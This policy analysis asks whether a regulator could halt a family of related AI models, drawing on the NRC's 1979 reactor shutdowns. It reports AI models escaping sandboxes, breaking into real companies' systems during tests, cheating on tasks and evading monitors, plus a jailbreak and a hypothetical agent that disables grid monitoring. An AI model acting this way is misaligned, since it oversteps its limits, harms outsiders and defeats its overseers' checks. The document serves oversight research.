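Models also run with other software: filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that look for bad behaviour, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model. The same fault in this software can affect quite different models, and one model can run with different software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.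 A fault in the weights would affect both, while a hole in Fable's filters would affect only Fable.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42 percent among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Among 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, it was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices.

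Sharing a developer raised these figures by an amount that depended on the leaderboard. On Hugging Face, a common developer added 6.6 percentage points and a common architecture, the basic layout of the network, added 7.6. On Helm, a common developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there, and the strongest models resembled one another even when different companies had made them. The regression implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74 percent of their shared errors.

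*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The high correlation shows that asking a second model adds little, but it doesn't show that the models share a fault. Two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss the same unexpected outcomes.

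Shared faults matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others without an answer key. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers, and some especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. A developer that uses one of its models to monitor another therefore risks the problem the NRC feared with the integrated control system, where one fault could disable both the main feedwater and its backup.

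### Traits that pass through training data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The experimenters instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes became enthusiastic about cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

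Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models. The risk is therefore mainly within model families, where harmless-looking data can carry a trait between models that started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* narrows the risk further by attributing the effect to LoRA, a form of retraining that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. The experiments behind this explanation used models with published weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works.

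Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used ordinary prose instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase existing text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by as much as 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. This preference is harmless, but earlier experiments had also passed on harmful behaviour through unrelated data. An inspector would not find such a fault by reading the training text.

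### Tracing a model's ancestry

The NRC knew who had designed each reactor, but AI developers may keep secret which earlier models theirs were derived from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, and a regulator who grouped models by developer would have put them in separate groups.

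A tester who has the weights of two models can check whether their training began from the same random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests for this that still work after a lot of further training. The tests identified the parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B that had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. They also found layers that Mistral-7B shared with StripedHyena-7B, a model from a different company.

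Developers of closed models keep the weights secret, so outsiders have to work from the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives two models many random prompts and counts how often their outputs match. If the outputs match more often than those of unrelated control models, one of the two models probably derives from the other.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training text, because later text leaves a stronger trace in the model. If a suspect model's outputs reflect the order of a developer's training documents, the suspect probably descends from that developer's model. The test requires at least part of the developer's training data, which the developer may not want to disclose. It also requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

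A regulator that can demand training records could often skip these tests. They would be most useful when records were missing or disputed, or when someone had built a new model from published weights without saying so.

### How much do one developer's models differ?

AI models with a common ancestry do not necessarily share a fault. Kovacs (2026) noted in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that in November 2026 Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes by its new Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gave the rates at which three Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox.

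Two months earlier, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had described simulated tests of eight Claude models. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In another, the models could not finish ordinary computing jobs without probing or breaking out of the sandbox.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares models from several developers, and one of its tests measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*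 (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further results, including those of the two Claude models.

| Behaviour tested | Developer | Rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Anthropic | Mythos 5: 39; Opus 5.5: 3.3; Mythos 5.2: 3.1 |
| Severely harmful act in a simulated hacking exercise | Anthropic | Mythos 5: 82; Mythos 5.1: 33; Opus 5: 31; Sonnet 4.6: 27; Sonnet 5: 12 |
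| Trying to leave the sandbox | Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6: 70; Mythos 5: 59; Opus 5: 15; Mythos 5.1: 0 |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0 |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | Anthropic | Fable 5.2: 4.1; Opus 5.5: 4.1 |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1; GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8 |

A model's developer gives some indication of how often it cheats. Of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a regulator had halted every Google model because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs, the halt would have covered Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated about an eighth as often, and missed SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9 percent of runs.

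Product names are also a poor guide to which models share faults. Mythos 5.2 behaved much more like Opus 5.5 than like Mythos 5. Which models should be grouped together also depends on the fault. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, but committed severely harmful acts in the hacking exercise only a third as often.

### Same weights, different behaviour

An experiment in Anthropic's September assessment helps explain such differences. The company was studying biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its trial-and-error training and trained it on a wider range of tasks that rewarded respecting limits, for example by giving up when a task was impossible. An automatic grader then scored the models' reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

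| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Released model | 4.1 |
| Copy trained on more tasks that reward respecting limits | 2.8 |

All three versions had the same base weights and early training, so the difference came from later training. Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks. It released a version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable, but later called leaving them out a mistake.

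Another Anthropic experiment supports the same conclusion. In a simulation, none of eight released Claude models attacked an outside company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

A fault in one model's behaviour is therefore a good reason to test other models built on the same base weights, but a weak reason to shut them all down. Dangerous knowledge is probably different, because if a base model learned from its training text how to make a weapon, models built on it are likely to retain that knowledge. Further training may only make them less likely to reveal it.

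### When models entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

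The same outside partner had built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

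The common factor here was a contractor's work, as it was for the five reactors whose pipes Stone and Webster checked with the same faulty program. The first remedy was to secure the test environments and look for other runs with the same problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case of similar severity.

But the open connection does not explain why the models behaved as they did, and they behaved differently:

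- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.
- Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In replays it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

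In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from that summer, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Misconfiguration cannot explain this incident because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models had also acted without authorisation in the UK evaluation.

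Some of the fault may therefore be common to the industry. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though warnings made four models cheat more.

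Developers commonly train models by rewarding high scores, which plausibly causes this fault. If so, the fault resembles a relief valve sticking open, which could happen in any maker's pressurized water reactor, and halting one developer's models would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Which models belong in one group?

A regulator would need to establish that several models are linked, and have evidence that the link carries the fault, before treating them as one group.

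| What the models share | When it would justify a group halt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The fault survives different kinds of further training | Records or an ancestry test, and the same failure in several descendants |
| Training data | A particular set of data causes the fault | Training records, and a copy that lacks the fault when trained without the data |
| Training methods | Models trained on the same flawed tasks fail in the same way | Training records, and copies trained with and without those tasks |
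| Software or safeguards | The software fails around different models; the halt should cover its use, not the models everywhere | Records of where it runs, and safe behaviour once someone has fixed it |
| Only a developer | At most briefly, while the developer traces the cause | Serious failures in several of its models |

A group of models defined by shared weights could include other companies' products. If the fault were in an open-weight base model, many developers might have built models from it, and a halt limited to the original developer would miss most of those models.

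A regulator of AI could test for shared faults more directly than the NRC could. The NRC could not cut off the feedwater at seven working reactors to see which ones could withstand it, so it had to reason from their design. When an AI model fails in some scenario, its developer can run the same scenario on all its other models, probably within days, and report which of them also fail. The regulator would therefore have less justification for assuming that models share a fault because they share a developer.

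A failure in these tests would be more convincing than a pass. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. In the company's later simulations of the hacking exercise, every model that did severe harm had in some way treated the situation as fake, and it was fake. A model might behave better or worse when its actions have real consequences. If a model had the same base weights as one that had done serious harm, and had trained on the same flawed tasks, a regulator could reasonably keep it shut down even after it passed the tests, until the developer had found the cause and shown that it was gone.

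## Could a government halt a family of AI models on the same grounds?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone until 1 July. This is the closest parallel so far to the 1979 shutdown, but unlike the Babcock and Wilcox licensees, Anthropic did not know what it had to change before restarting.

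### The withdrawal of June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

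The order covered a single set of weights, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

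*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run a copy.

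Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the government stopped one model for something at least eight others could do. Officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak, because Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its filters. That would be a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from weaker models, but the government never stated it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that other explanations were circulating, including anger that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company.

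The letter also set no conditions for restoring access. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who used the model.

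Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

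### Was any review available?

Anthropic had no right to a hearing, whereas a licensee in 1979 could ask for one, even if it came after restart. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency hearings and judicial review. Courts can still consider whether an agency has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on those grounds on 23 June. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court decided whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.

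There are good reasons to doubt that the Commerce Department's export powers cover remote use of an AI model. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never obtains the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

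The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can work backwards from one to the other. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, since some answers might themselves be controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the whole model and identified no such answers.

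### What other powers exist?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that a draft had set the limit at 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the aim as finding and patching vulnerabilities before the public could use a model. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, and Just Security pointed out that it cited no statute that would have allowed such licensing.

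After the June withdrawal, companies had a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that approval had in effect become a requirement. The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

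The European Union has a clearer power. Under its AI Act (2024), the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" that a model endangers the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model may pose this kind of systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

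If a developer offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding, much as the confirmatory orders did in 1979. But the recall power applies to "the model", so to halt a family, the Commission would probably have to justify the measure for each member.

American states can demand information and impose fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state has given an official the NRC's power to keep a product shut down until it is fixed.

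The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to take proportionate action after a serious incident, up to a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A developer that ignored the order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill does not specify what a developer must do to restart.

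Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

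Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", the term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The objection is reasonable, because a large company can afford inspectors and delays that might ruin a small one, and a company that helps write the rules can favour methods it already uses. Legislators could limit the first problem by exempting smaller developers. The second is harder to avoid, since the companies know the most about their models. The NRC had the same problem when it accepted restart criteria that Duke Power had drafted.

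### When a company halts itself

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

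OpenAI paused more than the one model that had got out, because others could have escaped through similar weaknesses. This followed the reasoning behind the 1979 shutdown, and OpenAI finished in 11 days. But the pause covered only training and testing, so customers kept the models they were already using. OpenAI also decided itself when to stop and whether the new containment was good enough, which in 1979 was Harold Denton's job at the NRC. A company that disagreed about the danger, as Babcock and Wilcox's managers did in 1979, would have carried on.

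### The 1979 reasoning, step by step

The NRC's case had seven parts. Some have good equivalents in AI, and a few would be easier to establish for AI models than they were for reactors.

| Step | Babcock and Wilcox, 1979 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A serious event | A core partly melted | Break-ins to real systems, with limited harm |
| A shared mechanism | Five design features | Sometimes; developers can test for it |
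| Frequent triggers | About two feedwater losses per reactor-year | Countable, but developers hold the records |
| Weak backups | Auxiliary feedwater of unknown reliability | Filters and monitors that people can bypass |
| A legal test | Reasonable assurance of safety | None for AI in US federal law; systemic risk in the EU |
| A list of fixes | Five actions in each order | No standard list |
| A named official | Denton | Lutnick in June; nobody in general |

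The June order followed a demonstration of a jailbreak, with no known attack, so it was closer to the NRC's earthquake shutdowns of March 1979 than to the Babcock and Wilcox shutdown, which followed a serious accident. A halt without an accident or attack can be justified if the defect is clear. The NRC could point to an error in a computer program, but Anthropic and the government still disagreed about what the jailbreak proved.

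The incidents where models broke into real companies' systems during tests are a better match for an accident, although they did far less damage than a melted core. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident would count if a model killed at least ten people, caused $100 million in damage, resisted shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal nobody had given it. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, that could exclude the OpenAI incident that prompted the bill. A lawyer might argue that a test that reaches other companies' computers is no longer under control, but Congress could settle the matter by amending the bill to cover any test that affects outsiders.

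A common developer is weak evidence of a common fault, while common weights or training tasks can be much stronger evidence. The June order at least covered two products with the same weights. Several proposed laws instead select models by size. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 U.S. House bill, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tech Policy Press argues that such thresholds are only a first screen, because further training can change a model's abilities with little computing power. A size threshold identifies powerful models, but a regulator would still need to know which earlier models they were built from to determine which ones share a fault.

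**Frequent triggers.** The NRC staff had to estimate how often reactors lost their feedwater from reports that utilities filed for other reasons. A developer that runs its own models can search its records for every time a dangerous situation arose, and count how often the model behaved badly. If the law gave a regulator access to those records, it would have a much better figure than the NRC had. Public tests don't supply this figure because they measure what a model does in a difficult situation, not how often users put it in one.

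**Weak backups.** Anthropic has acknowledged that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also relies on monitoring. Blocking a known technique 99 percent of the time is useful but tells little about the next technique, and attackers can keep trying. If each new attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

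**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.**

Unlike a faulty pump, a person trying to misuse a model can look for new ways around a safeguard after it passes a test. A regulator therefore can't treat the safeguard's measured failure rate against deliberate misuse as fixed, and should also ask how quickly the developer would notice and stop an attack.

The largest gap is the lack of a legal test. The NRC licensed each reactor on the basis of reasonable assurance that it was safe, and its staff then lost that assurance. A US developer needs no licence to release a model, so there is no official finding of safety to lose. The government must instead find a reason to intervene, and in June it chose a rule about foreign military intelligence, which has little to do with whether a product is safe.

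Congress could require a licence for AI models, or it could leave the burden of proof with the government and define when the government may intervene. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, takes the second approach. An independent body would have to validate the danger, the agency would have to explain its decision in writing, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Under those rules, the NRC could hardly have closed seven reactors in April 1979, when two of the three figures in its risk formula were missing. The proposal would prevent arbitrary orders but also some justified ones, unless it allowed a short halt while experts checked the evidence.

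The list of five actions let licensees know when they had done enough. Anthropic has proposed a scale that could help officials write a similar list for jailbreaks. It measures how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a regulator should check it against real attacks before relying on it.

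Lutnick signed both the order and the release, so it was clear who was responsible. Denton's releases came with a safety evaluation that outsiders could read, though they sometimes read it too late. The Commerce Department published no equivalent for Fable 5, and the public learned about the government's tests from Anthropic.

### Switching off a model

A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls or rents, is far easier to stop than a reactor. Anthropic removed both of its models within hours, while Duke Power took three weeks to shut down its three units one after another. Because a hosted model can also be restarted quickly, a government can use much shorter halts, measured in days, and cut off particular functions or groups of users first. The AI Kill Switch Act lists milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier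 version.

Open-weight models are much harder to halt than hosted ones. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer has no control over the copies once it has published the weights. A government could order large cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would cut off many ordinary users, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power could keep running it. The US voluntary framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Because open models would stay available, the case for halting a hosted model is also weaker when an open one already has the same ability, as Kimi K2.7 apparently did in June.

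Utilities could replace a closed reactor's electricity by burning more oil or coal. An AI customer may find it harder to switch to a substitute, because its software is built around a particular model and its staff are used to it. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*, Legion claimed in its lawsuit that losing Fable 5 disrupted its business every day, although the model had been public for only about three days. The disruption would be greater for companies that had built on a model for a year.

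Some of those users protect other people. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the June order took the best models away from people who defend computer systems. CEPA, a policy institute, reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon research at Anthropic's request, reached a similar conclusion.

Substitutes can also be more dangerous than the model they replace. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Fable 5.2. If those rates held in real use, halting Fable 5.2 for cheating would increase total cheating if more than about a twelfth of its work moved to Grok 4.7, even if the rest of the work went undone. A newer model in the same family may also be better trained than the one that failed, so halting the whole family could send users back to an older, worse product. In 1979, no improved version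 of the reactor was ready to replace the ones that were shut down.

### The case for halting a whole family, and against

A halt is most valuable in the first days after a serious event, when nobody knows the cause. Models built on the same weights may be running millions of times a day, so a shared fault could do harm again before investigators find it. Stopping them for a few days costs far less than stopping reactors for weeks, and a mistaken halt is easy to reverse. A halt also gives the developer, which has the records and the models, a strong reason to trace the fault quickly. If the regulator waited for proof, the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

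However, a developer can often test its other models for the same failure within days, so the regulator need not assume that they share it. If those models stayed on during the tests, hospitals, programmers and security staff would keep a service they depend on. The regulator could focus on the functions that had caused harm, such as changing live computer systems without supervision.

A family-wide power is also open to abuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that nobody could tell whether the June order was about safety or punishment, given the government's quarrel with Anthropic over military use. An official who can close a company's whole product line can put much more pressure on it than one who can stop a single model. A published test, written reasons and a deadline would make abuse harder to hide.

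The threat of a shutdown can also discourage disclosure. In December 1978 Lucius Cartin of Babcock and Wilcox advised against telling the NRC about missing analyses, partly because the agency might shut plants down. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins and published what it found. A company that expected one such disclosure to stop all its models might search less carefully. Compulsory reporting and shorter halts for companies that come forward would help, but a company could still choose not to look for problems.

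A family-wide halt seems justified only when the event was grave and there is some evidence, beyond the models' shared developer, of a common cause. The halt should end automatically within days unless tests show that the other models share the fault.

### An example: a fault in a shared base model

A hypothetical developer builds three products from one base model: a coding agent, an office assistant, and a monitor that watches the coding agent and can stop it. The developer licenses the same weights to a second company, which makes a customer-service agent, and publishes a copy for anyone to download. It also sells a newer coding agent built on a different base model.

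While maintaining a power company's computers, the older coding agent turns off the software that monitors the grid. A fault then spreads unnoticed, and a city loses electricity for a day. Investigators trace the agent's action to the base model's training data, which included manuals where a certain log message meant that monitoring could be switched off.

The NRC staff's formula can be adapted to this case:

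**harmful acts per day = A × B × C**

A × B × C gives how often the agent turns monitoring off without being stopped. A is the number of times a day the agent meets the message, B is the chance that it then turns monitoring off, and C is the chance that the monitor fails to stop it. Suppose the agent does 2 million tasks a day and meets the message once in every 20,000, so A is 100. In tests, B was 2 percent. The developer had believed the monitor missed only 5 percent of harmful acts, which gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. But the monitor was trained on the same manuals as the agent and has the same fault, so it misses half of these acts, and the true rate is 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 a day. Staff would catch and reverse most of them.

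For five days, the regulator stops every product built on those weights. The developer and the second company replay the event 3,000 times with each product. If a product never fails in 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 with about 95 percent confidence.

| Product | Result of 3,000 replays | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Older coding agent | 60 harmful acts | Stays off |
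| Monitor | Misses half of the harmful acts | Developer replaces it with an unrelated model |
| Second company's agent | 45 harmful acts | Stays off |
| Office assistant | No harmful acts | Returns, without permission to change live systems |
| Newer coding agent, different base model | No harmful acts | Runs throughout |
| Downloaded copies | Depends on later training | Public warning; no recall possible |

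The assistant returns to service with limits, in case the tests missed something. For the older agent, the regulator requires a filter that removes the message before the agent reads it, and a monitor from a different model family. If the filter works 99 percent of the time and the new monitor misses 5 percent of harmful acts, the rate of undetected harmful acts becomes 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 a day, or one in about 1,000 days. An official confirms the tests, publishes the results and lets the agent restart. Later, the developer trains a new base model without the manuals, much as the 1979 licensees installed safety-grade equipment after their reactors were running again.

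In late 2026 no US official clearly had the authority to order all of this. Export controls restrict foreign users, and the voluntary framework has no published procedure for stopping a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act against the first developer if the blackout cost at least $100 million. It would probably not apply to the second company, whose agent had the same fault but had not yet caused an incident. The NRC could act against Duke Power after an accident at Met Ed's plant because both companies held NRC licences.
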